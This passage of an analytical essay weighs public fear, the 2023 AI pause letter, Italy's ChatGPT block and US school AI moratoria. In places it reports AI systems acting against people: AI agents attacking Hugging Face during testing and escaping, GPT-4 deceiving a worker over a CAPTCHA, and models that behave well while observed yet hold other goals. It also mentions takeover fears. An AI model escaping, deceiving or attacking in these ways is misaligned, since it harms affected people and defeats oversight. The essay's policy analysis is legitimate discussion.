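People paid roughly in line with the odds for the money, but making the shock 99 times as likely raised what they paid by less than half. Sunstein infers that a vivid disaster can create demand for regulation that does little good, and that politicians and interest groups can exploit this by describing the worst case without giving its probability.

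He thinks governments should still give public fear some weight. Frightened people suffer, and they change their behavior in harmful ways, for instance by driving instead of flying. If information doesn't calm them but a cheap precaution would, the precaution may be worth taking even though the danger is small.

### Fear as moral knowledge

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a much larger role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he observes that technology's effects now reach across the planet and far into the future, while the ability to predict them lags behind. He also thinks people see most clearly what they value when they might lose it. He concludes that they have a duty to imagine the distant harm a technology could do and to let that thought move them. He calls this the "heuristics of fear," a deliberate concern for people not yet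 born, which he distinguishes from ordinary fear for one's own safety.

From this Jonas derives a rule for decisions under uncertainty. People may gamble with what belongs to them, but not with the existence of humanity. When a technology could destroy humanity or what makes life human, the worse forecast should count for more than the better one, even if it is less probable. Sunstein would say this rule makes a principle of probability neglect. Jonas could answer that multiplying probabilities by outcomes suits repeated bets, in which losses and gains even out, but that no later gain could make up for human extinction.

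Jonas's rule does not by itself justify closing Germany's reactors, because a reactor accident can ruin a region but not end humanity. He also allows a society to take an extreme risk to escape a supreme evil, though never merely to make life better. Applied to AI, this would rule out staking humanity's future on new cures. It might allow a democracy to build a dangerous system because a tyranny is about to build one, but anyone making that argument would have to show that the tyranny really was close to doing so.

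Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends ordinary people's emotions about ordinary risks. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she rejects the idea that emotion is the opposite of reason. She argues that emotions such as fear, indignation and sympathy are also judgments about value, and that they can alert people to moral features of a risk that a death rate leaves out. Ten deaths among volunteers and ten among neighbors whom nobody consulted look the same in a table of fatalities, but most people feel that they differ, and Roeser agrees.

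Several qualities in Slovic's dread cluster fit this reading well. Lack of control and an unfair split of dangers and benefits are reasons to object to a technology, as well as triggers of alarm. Roeser also accepts that emotions can mislead, as when fear rests on a factual mistake. Her remedy is public discussion in which people test their feelings against the evidence and against other feelings. A German who dreads radiation, for example, should also consider the people who breathe a coal plant's smoke. The weakness of her approach is that it offers no simple test for telling a fear that reveals an injustice from one that only seems to.

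### Four ways policy can treat fear

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model next month. The model would help doctors diagnose rare diseases. Outside testers suspect, but cannot show, that it would also help an amateur make a biological weapon. Many people are frightened and want the company to wait.

Regulators could ignore the fear and approve the release once its expected benefits appeared to outweigh its expected harm. The German study is a good argument for this approach because its calculation revealed victims whom the public had overlooked. In the AI case, though, regulators would need a probability for the weapon. If they left it out because nobody had measured the risk, they would in effect be assuming that the risk was zero. A quick release could also backfire. Slovic points out that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet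 led to tighter regulation of the nuclear industry and stronger opposition to it.

Acting on public fear would mean holding the model back until the public relaxed, which could happen without any improvement in the model. In well under a year, German policy changed from extending reactor lifetimes to closing reactors. A regulator that followed public feeling this closely would slow AI development after a frightening incident and let it move fast in calm periods, even when models were becoming more dangerous but nothing had yet gone wrong.

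Jarvis and colleagues favor educating the public and policymakers about the health effects of air pollution. The same approach to an AI model would let the company release it on the experts' schedule, perhaps after a few weeks of public explanation. Education works best when experts know something that the public does not. Experts on coal smoke do, but nobody knows the odds that a new model will help someone build a weapon, so an honest campaign would mostly teach people how uncertain the experts are. Sunstein adds that discussing a small risk can increase fear by bringing the worst case to mind, and that changing the subject sometimes calms people better. Changing the subject would also relieve the pressure on an AI company to make its model safer.

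The remaining approach, closest to Roeser's, treats fear as evidence about values, consent and trust. Regulators would ask people what they object to, and the length of any delay would depend on the answers. If patients worry that a hospital will use the model without telling them, a disclosure rule might solve the problem in weeks. If people distrust the company's own tests, the release could wait for outside evaluators to repeat them. If they object that a private firm is exposing them to a mass-casualty weapon for its own profit, a notice or label would not be enough, and the company would have to remove the dangerous ability or wait for a public decision.

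This approach suits AI best, because it does not require a probability that nobody has. But it can be slow. The residents' panel in Cambridge took about six months to make a recommendation on one kind of laboratory, while AI companies now release models every few weeks. Well-organized groups can dominate public hearings, and a model released in California affects people in countries that held no hearing. Consultation also cannot replace measurement where measurement is possible. A German panel on nuclear power that asked only about trust and consent might never have heard from the people living downwind of the coal plants.

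### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers have long measured the harm that nuclear power causes. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. For nuclear power, they estimated fewer than 0.1, including deaths from accidents among workers and the public. These figures predate Fukushima, but the gap is so wide that even a much worse accident record would not close it. People who say the public fears nuclear power too much are comparing that fear with estimates like these.

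The worst harms people expect from AI have no such record. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a lost war, so there is no death rate to show that the fear is exaggerated. The lack of deaths so far is weak reassurance, because the systems people fear most are more capable than any that companies have released, but it does not show that the fear is justified either. Investigators can count cases of harms that have already happened, such as fraud or bad medical advice, and the German method of comparing the world with and without a technology could work for these.

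Slovic's findings also suggest that the public could fear AI too much or too little. A system that escapes human control is new, hard to observe and potentially deadly to everyone, so people may dread it more than the evidence warrants. But people mostly encounter AI as a chatbot that helps with homework or email, and familiarity tends to make a hazard seem smaller. Too little fear was not a serious possibility with reactors after Fukushima.

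Closing a reactor ends the danger of a meltdown there once the fuel has cooled, whatever other countries do, but a country that delays an AI model is still exposed to models that others build. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download also cannot take back the copies, whereas Germany could shut down reactors that had run for decades.

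## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, earlier that month. Unlike the reactor closures in Japan and Germany, which followed an accident, the pause was meant to come before one. No leading company complied, but people still use many of the arguments that the letter provoked.

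### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to begin the pause immediately. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, counts the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its founders. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Companies could go on selling existing products and doing other AI research.

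During the six months, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", almost the same standard that the Cambridge review board had set for gene splicing. A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a precedent, but those principles set a much lower standard, that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The letter also called on developers to help governments create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, label AI-generated media and make companies liable for harm.

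The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work the letter called for would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it. The letter did not explain what should happen if the six months ran out before the protocols were ready. The closest it came to a condition for lifting the pause was a sentence saying that developers should build powerful systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. That condition, strictly applied, could have made the pause indefinite.

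The limit was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied that the total computation used to train a model is a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply above a compute threshold. But OpenAI had stopped revealing how its products worked, which made it hard for anyone else to work out where to set a threshold based on GPT-4.

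### The people who signed

More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on March 29. By August 2026 the institute's counter showed 31,810 signatures. The best-known signers were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and two leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom had advised on the text.

Pranksters at first added false names to the list of signatories, including China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who opposed the letter. The institute then began verifying signatures. Musk's involvement also raised questions about motive. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018, and his foundation had given the institute more than €3.5 million in 2021, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported.

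The institute cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent, but several of the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were deferring their own experiments. The institute said that only a "very small pool" of developers could train a model beyond GPT-4, so nearly all the letter's signers were asking others to stop. The institute believed the companies would welcome a pause if their competitors had to join it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its article.

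### Objections from opposite sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, declined to sign. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter asked for "too little to solve it". He expected that if anyone built an AI far smarter than people with methods like today's, everyone on Earth would die. The field had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers would have to succeed at the first critical attempt, because nobody would survive a failure and learn from it.

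Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap training computation, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. They would have to be willing to bomb a data center in a country that refused to join. He later explained that he did not mean nuclear strikes, but that the allied countries should destroy the data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The plan amounts to a prohibition, and Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt it.

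Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also thought that six months would make little difference, in his case because he believed the danger was remote. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he imagined a 50-year journey to human-level AI and asked what good half a year would do at the start of it. LeCun agreed that the question was premature, comparing it to trying to design seat belts for a car that does not exist. Their timetable now looks much too slow. Within three and a half years, AI was helping to build its own successors, and Amodei was warning that the process could become too fast for humans to control.

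LeCun compared the proposal to "obscurantism" and said that the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. He favored regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. Yet he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research, so his distinction did not clearly exempt the training runs covered by the proposed pause. A rule limited to released products would also not have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

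Ng rejected the comparison with Asilomar. He thought the biologists had been right to take precautions, because no government can recall an escaped germ. But a government can order a company to switch off its servers, he argued, and he considered it implausible that an AI could escape by outsmarting billions of people in the coming decades, perhaps even centuries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped without outsmarting humanity.

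The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models. Its authors were unhappy to be cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust the systems too much and distracts from how companies already exploit workers, take data, flood the world with synthetic media and concentrate power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for what their products generate. They also objected to the idea that society can choose only how fast to run a race that companies started for profit.

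The institute answered that it cared about present harms too and had supported laws against them. The letter did ask for liability rules and for ways to identify synthetic media, and Gebru and colleagues welcomed the second. But they had a good point that stopping the next model for six months would have done nothing for workers or artists whom existing models were already harming. Ng shared their dislike of hype, though not their view of the industry. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* he thanked Emily Bender, one of the four, for her line-by-line criticism of the letter.

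### What counts as a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, held a debate about pausing AI. The organizer wrote in *AI Pause Debate Week* that the letter seemed unlikely to succeed but had drawn substantial attention to slowing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was and whether they wanted one.

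The blogger Scott Alexander sorted their views into five positions in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

| Position | What would stop, and when | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of frontier models, now | The calendar, after six months or somewhat longer |
| Surgical pause | Training of frontier models, just before they become dangerous | Rivals catching up |
| Regulatory pause | Training of frontier models, until an agency can vet them | The agency's approval, model by model |
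| Total stop | All frontier development, worldwide | Possibly nothing for decades |
| No pause | Nothing | Does not apply |

The letter had asked for a simple pause. Many participants had signed it, but the organizers could find nobody to defend a simple pause. Alexander concluded that people had signed a compromise to show support for something else. Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything.

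A surgical pause is timed to help most. Suppose American companies are about to build a dangerous model and China is two years behind. The Americans could stop for just under two years, do as much safety research as possible, and still finish first. They would need to recognize the dangerous model before building it and know how far behind their rivals are. Holly Elmore, who organized protests against AI companies, thought the categories exaggerated the difference between a pause and a regulatory pause. She told Alexander that most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one that would last until safety research or regulation succeeded.

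### Whether anyone could enforce it

David Manheim favored a moratorium but argued in *What's in a Pause?* that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary one, let alone enforce it. A company might announce a pause, keep working and release its models slightly later. If it did stop alone, the least responsible developers would gain. Manheim proposed that countries immediately pass laws, to take effect in 2025, that would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. The delay would give governments time to create that body.

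In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that enforcement would fail even with laws in place. Companies would move training to countries without a pause, the least cautious researchers would follow, and firms would exploit loopholes. A limit on model size, for example, would miss a smaller but more efficient model. Enforcement would also become harder every year as chips became cheaper. She feared that a pause strict enough to prevent all this would need a world authority so powerful that it might become a permanent tyranny.

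One participant pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Manheim answered that fewer had done so than would have without treaties, and that bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals had worked. Alexander thought tyranny was an unlikely result, since global treaties that fail usually do so because countries do not sign or keep them. He also saw no harm in starting talks, because the United States could negotiate a pause and sign only if enough other countries did.

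Matthew Barnett worried that a pause would become permanent, as some temporary moratoria had, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Germany's 2011 moratorium also fits his description. Most participants, though, expected any ban to fail eventually, because better chips and methods would let people train advanced AI on a laptop.

### The overhang argument

Belrose's other main objection was that a pause could make AI more dangerous once it ended. If a law forbade anyone to train a model above a certain size, Belrose argued, chipmakers would still improve their chips, and researchers would still find better training methods, if more slowly, by experimenting with smaller models. The best model that companies could build would therefore pull further ahead of the best one they had built, a gap known as an overhang. When the law lapsed, companies would rush to close the gap, and capabilities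 that would have arrived gradually would arrive together. Safety researchers would then have no chance to find faults in the models in between, or to use those models to help check the new one.

Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow fourfold over a five-year pause. If better methods also doubled what a given amount of computing can achieve over those five years, a company spending the same amount as before could train a model with eight times as much effective computing on the day the pause ended. Without the pause, it would have reached the same point in three doublings, with 20 months to study each model before the next.

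By the same arithmetic, the argument is a weak objection to the letter, because hardware and methods together would add only about 23 percent over six months. The jump would be larger if companies stockpiled chips during the pause, and some people expect chips to improve much faster. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* assumed three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last, which gives a 64-fold increase. At Belrose's rate, better hardware would give only a 2.3-fold increase over the same period.

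An overhang also does damage only if the limit ends suddenly and progress catches up with where it would have been, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains. It contrasts two simple models. In one, companies return at once to the old curve, so the company in the example jumps straight to eight. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so the company starts again from one and needs five more years to reach eight. The real outcome would probably be somewhere in between.

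These models imply that the more harm an overhang does, the less delay the pause has achieved. If companies catch up completely, the jump is large and the pause has not delayed the most powerful model. If they do not catch up, there is no jump and the world has gained five years. This supports the main reply to the overhang argument. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that delay is the direct effect of a pause and the overhang is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect matters more should have to show it.

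There is little historical evidence of overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports a possible case in the tonnage of the American navy between the world wars. Italy's navy may also show an overhang, but the navies of the other great powers do not.

A pause could also include measures against an overhang. Governments could raise the limit in stages, although Belrose doubted that politics would produce such a careful schedule. *We're Not Ready* describes a pause that would cover advanced chip production and research on better methods as well as training. Developers would resume when they could see how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again after that step. This would create less of an overhang but require governments to control far more of the economy.

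In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument. They think some safety research has to happen one discovery after another, so building models sooner does not speed it up. They also accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of using the overhang to justify moving fast in 2023 and then rushing to build far more computing hardware, which enlarges any later overhang. Altman's conduct is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but Belrose's argument does not depend on whether he was sincere.

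According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one opponent of a pause counts today's small overhang among the signs that AI development is going well, and argues that pausing would put this good fortune at risk.

### What happened after the letter

The six months passed without a pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The letter's supporters could point to some movement in policy. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, used the letter to urge countries to adopt its ethical guidelines for AI faster. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety and security that autumn. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* described the order as the most notable step. The letter's influence is hard to judge because ChatGPT's popularity was pushing governments in the same direction.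 Manheim called the six-month proposal a distraction but said it had made a moratorium easier to discuss.

### What to do with the extra time

In September 2026 Amodei, who was by then calling for companies to pace their work, wrote that the proposals of 2023 "made little sense". For him, the question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. He thought the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, and so thinks extra time is now worth having.

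Belrose had made a similar case in 2023. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced theories that turned out to be wrong or irrelevant. A pause would have left them with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Other participants replied that a model can behave well in front of people who have power over it and still have different goals. Alexander had asked a handful of safety researchers whether they needed stronger models, and they told him they "still have their hands full with GPT-4". The institute's FAQ mentioned a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Researchers therefore had something to study in 2023, though much less than they have now.

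Amodei is probably right about the timing for this kind of research. A six-month pause in 2023 would at best have delayed every later model by six months. Researchers would have had six more months with GPT-4 but no extra time with the models of 2026. A pause in 2026 would give them more time with the systems that worry them most.

But the letter also called for auditors, regulators, liability rules and a way to track computing power, and none of these has to wait for a more capable model. Amodei now wants evaluators inside every frontier company and more time for public debate. Companies could have admitted evaluators in 2023, and six more months would have helped governments that take years to write a law or negotiate a treaty. The weakness in this defense of the pause is that companies and governments could have done all of this without one. Manheim wanted those institutions urgently but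 thought a voluntary six-month pause was neither necessary nor sufficient for building them.

Supporters of an early pause also argue that it would have let companies practice verifying one another's promises while the stakes were low, which might have made a later pause easier to arrange. Waiting for the best moment is also risky if nobody can recognize it. Yudkowsky warned in 2023 that a company might cross a critical line without noticing. Amodei himself puts the useful period for a pause within a few years, since he considers the models of 2023 too weak to learn from and fears that by 2027 a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

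## Blocking the use of AI in Italy in 2023 and American schools in 2026

While the signers of the 2023 letter were asking companies to stop training new models, Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT, which was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, stopped many of their students from using AI at school. Both measures restricted only deployment, so AI companies could keep developing new models.

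### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, learned of the bug from press reports and on March 30 ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in the country at the time.

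The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets national regulators temporarily limit the use of personal data. The bug prompted the investigation, but the main legal grounds concerned how ChatGPT normally worked. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, lists them: OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, it had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

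Because these were possible breaches of an existing law, the authority, unlike supporters of a pause in training, did not have to predict a future disaster. The block was also set from the start to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to the authority's statement, reprinted in VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023).

In a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the authority's president had signed the order alone, as a matter of special urgency, without explaining what was so urgent. The full board ratified it on April 8.

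### What OpenAI changed

The board met OpenAI's managers by video on April 5. Six days later, it set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and offered to suspend the block once OpenAI had met the first seven. The table groups the main conditions.

| What the authority required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses the data of users and non-users | April 30 | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
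| Let people object to the use of their data for training | April 30 | Added online forms |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible | April 30 | Took requests by form or email while it continued to research correction |
| Stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training | April 30 | Relied on "legitimate interest", another basis the GDPR allows |
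| Ask users their age | April 30 | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Plan a system to verify ages | May 31, for use by September 30 | Said on September 29 that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the authority | May 15 | Arranged a newspaper interview, newspaper notices and a web page |

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions, and the authority let ChatGPT return (IAPP, *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). OpenAI offered its new objection form to users across Europe, not just in Italy.

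OpenAI could make these fixes in a few weeks, without changing how the model worked, because they involved notices, forms and registration pages. ChatGPT could still generate false statements about people, and a ten-year-old could still get access by entering a false date of birth.

OpenAI had more trouble with the two conditions due after ChatGPT's return. The authority objected strongly to the information campaign because OpenAI had launched it without agreeing on the content with the authority. It also found OpenAI's later proposals inadequate. By then Italians were using ChatGPT again, so the authority had lost its best means of pressure, although it could still have imposed another block.

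### The fine and the court

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for failings over transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training, €5.68 million was for the inadequate information campaign, and €320,000 was for failing to notify the authority of the data breach, which had potentially affected 440 Italian users. The authority also ordered a new six-month information campaign.

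The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, the lead regulator for a company's cross-border data processing is the one in the EU country where the company has its main or only base. OpenAI had no such base when the block began, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base. The court held that the Italian regulator should then have handed the case to the Irish one, even though the Italian proceedings had begun lawfully the month before.

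The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm nevertheless argues, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), that the result amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European GDPR fine for generative AI had reached a final decision.

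The judgment does not affect the 2023 block, because OpenAI had challenged only the later decision. The court also noted that national regulators can still take urgent provisional measures. The Italian regulator could therefore still stop a product quickly in an emergency, but the Irish regulator would usually decide whether to punish a company based in Ireland.

### What happened to programmers' work

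The block applied in Italy but not in neighboring countries, so economists could compare programmers inside and outside Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how the hourly output of Italian users changed after the block and subtracted the change among users in other European countries. The two groups had worked at very similar rates on the business days before the block.

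Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no difference on the Friday when the authority announced the order, or over the following weekend. They suggest that weekend programmers may depend less on ChatGPT, or may find it easier to get around a block from home. Italians could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, or Tor, which hides a user's location. Use of such tools rose after the order, so much of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT.

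However, a later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found in a sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block. It also reports that Italian searches for "VPN" rose during the block and returned to their earlier level afterward. Workarounds make the measured effect too small, because some people counted as blocked still had ChatGPT. If a fifth of the developers had kept access and lost no productivity, an average fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of about 11 percent among the rest.

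These estimates differ too much to give a single figure for how much ChatGPT helped programmers. They also measure only the loss of ChatGPT, since GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. A month is long enough to show the disruption when a tool suddenly disappears and how fast people get around the block, but too short to show whether programmers would have adapted or beginners would have become more skilled. The studies count code, so they cannot be used to judge whether the gain in privacy was worth the lost work.

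### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

Los Angeles schools had blocked ChatGPT once before, in December 2022, and New York schools had done so in January 2023, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the technology, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for students, Ed, which later failed, according to Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*.

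On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrollment. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that high school students may still use AI in limited ways, for topics such as AI literacy and career readiness. The rules also allow assistive technology for students who have disabilities or are learning English.

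The Los Angeles school district restricted generative AI for students of all ages. On September 1, officials announced that software now blocked every generative AI tool on the district's student laptops and tablets, which surprised parents and even the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The restriction applies for the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines, according to *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026).

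In New York, parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that supporters of the restrictions doubted the academic value of many AI programs and feared that students would rely on them instead of thinking critically. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, said that parents were upset by "horror stories" about AI. He called AI "a very dangerous thing" and wanted schools to avoid new products until someone had properly vetted them. Schools can reasonably require such vetting, which puts the burden of proof on the companies selling the products, whether or not the horror stories are typical.

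New York also limits teachers, who may use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but not to grade work, monitor behavior, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans. The city had told principals in July to pause software purchases while it finished the policy.

Neither district controls what students do on their own devices. Ross (2026) notes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at home through personal accounts. In a 2025 survey by the research organization RAND, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54 percent of middle and high school students said they used AI for school.

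### What the research on students can support

Two months after the announcements, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research in the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the others describe how people use AI without trying to measure its effects. Of the 868 newest papers, 201 used a randomized trial or a similar comparison, but only 32 of those met the standard. The collection consists mostly of preprints, and an AI model did the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

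Only five of the 42 studies of student use took place in American schools. Most of the new studies took place in universities. The review could not determine whether any gains in learning last, and it found little evidence on whether AI widens the gap between richer and poorer students.

The clearest pattern is that students can learn less when AI does the work for them. Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with AI finished faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. After ChatGPT appeared, American students on an online mathematics platform spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the easily pasted problems in supervised tests.

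Results are better, though still mixed, when students use AI to explain material or guide practice. In a trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more about it than the others, immediately afterward and a week later. An AI tutor for American middle school students significantly improved their results on the material they practiced only when they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

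The restrictions fit this evidence poorly. The districts can easily block supervised AI tutoring in class, which is more likely to help students, but they can't stop students from having a chatbot do their assignments at home, which is the most harmful use. New York also lets teachers plan lessons with AI. In a Turkish trial, giving teachers a general AI tool lowered their students' motivation. The teachers mostly used it to generate materials, which they barely revised. In a study in England, however, AI saved teachers preparation time with no detectable loss of quality in their lesson plans.

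### Waiting or running trials

Weak evidence gives schools a good reason not to put AI in every classroom. Any harm would fall on children who did not choose the tool, and most of them would probably lose little from a year without an unproven tutor. A cautious district could defend a moratorium on those grounds using even a mild version of the precautionary principle.

A moratorium improves the evidence only if someone uses the time to collect it. New York's lasts one year regardless of what researchers learn. If nobody runs trials, officials in September 2027 will face the same choice and have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, much of it about university students and older models.

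Districts could run trials during the moratorium by choosing a few schools at random to use one specific tool under supervision. The other schools would keep the moratorium and serve as the comparison group, and districts would then test all the students without AI. Walker and colleagues likewise advise schools to evaluate particular tools for particular purposes in the setting where they will use them. One year is enough time for such a trial. A five-month trial with 770 Taiwanese high school students found that a tutor that adapted the order of exercises to each student raised scores on a test taken without AI.

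New York's limited use of AI in high schools could be a start, but results from teenagers would be weak evidence about eight-year-olds. The case for waiting is stronger for the youngest children, and trials could begin with teachers' tools or with older pupils. Home use would also make any comparison less clear, as VPNs did in Italy, so researchers would need to ask students what they use outside school.

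### Slowing deployment without slowing development

Italy got quick changes because it gave one company a list of demands, a deadline and a chance to return to the Italian market. The school restrictions put less pressure on AI companies, since the moratoria can expire without any change to the products. Districts that buy software could demand more, for instance by refusing to buy an AI tutor until its maker showed that students who had used it did better on a later test taken without it.

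Officials can also reverse a block on use easily, which makes it a low-risk precaution when they are unsure, because a mistake need not last. Italy restored ChatGPT within a month, whereas Japan has spent years restarting its nuclear reactors. But a block can end before anyone has solved the problem. New York and Los Angeles softened their first bans within months, and three years later they were restricting AI again over similar worries.

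Blocks like these suit harms caused by particular people using a product, such as a child letting a chatbot write every essay. They do little to protect against a model that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face.

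## How long a delay is worth its cost

Officials could easily reverse the blocks on ChatGPT in Italy and in American schools, but nobody could undo the release of an AI system that went on to kill most of humanity. That risk is a reason to wait before releasing advanced AI. Waiting also postpones the benefits, and if those include cures for diseases, people would die who could have been saved. Economists and philosophers have built models that weigh the risk against the lost benefits. The best course is to adopt AI over several decades in some models and to launch it at once in others, largely because the models count different things.

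### The value of waiting for information

The basic idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development of natural areas when its full consequences are uncertain. They found that waiting has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and waiting brings new information.

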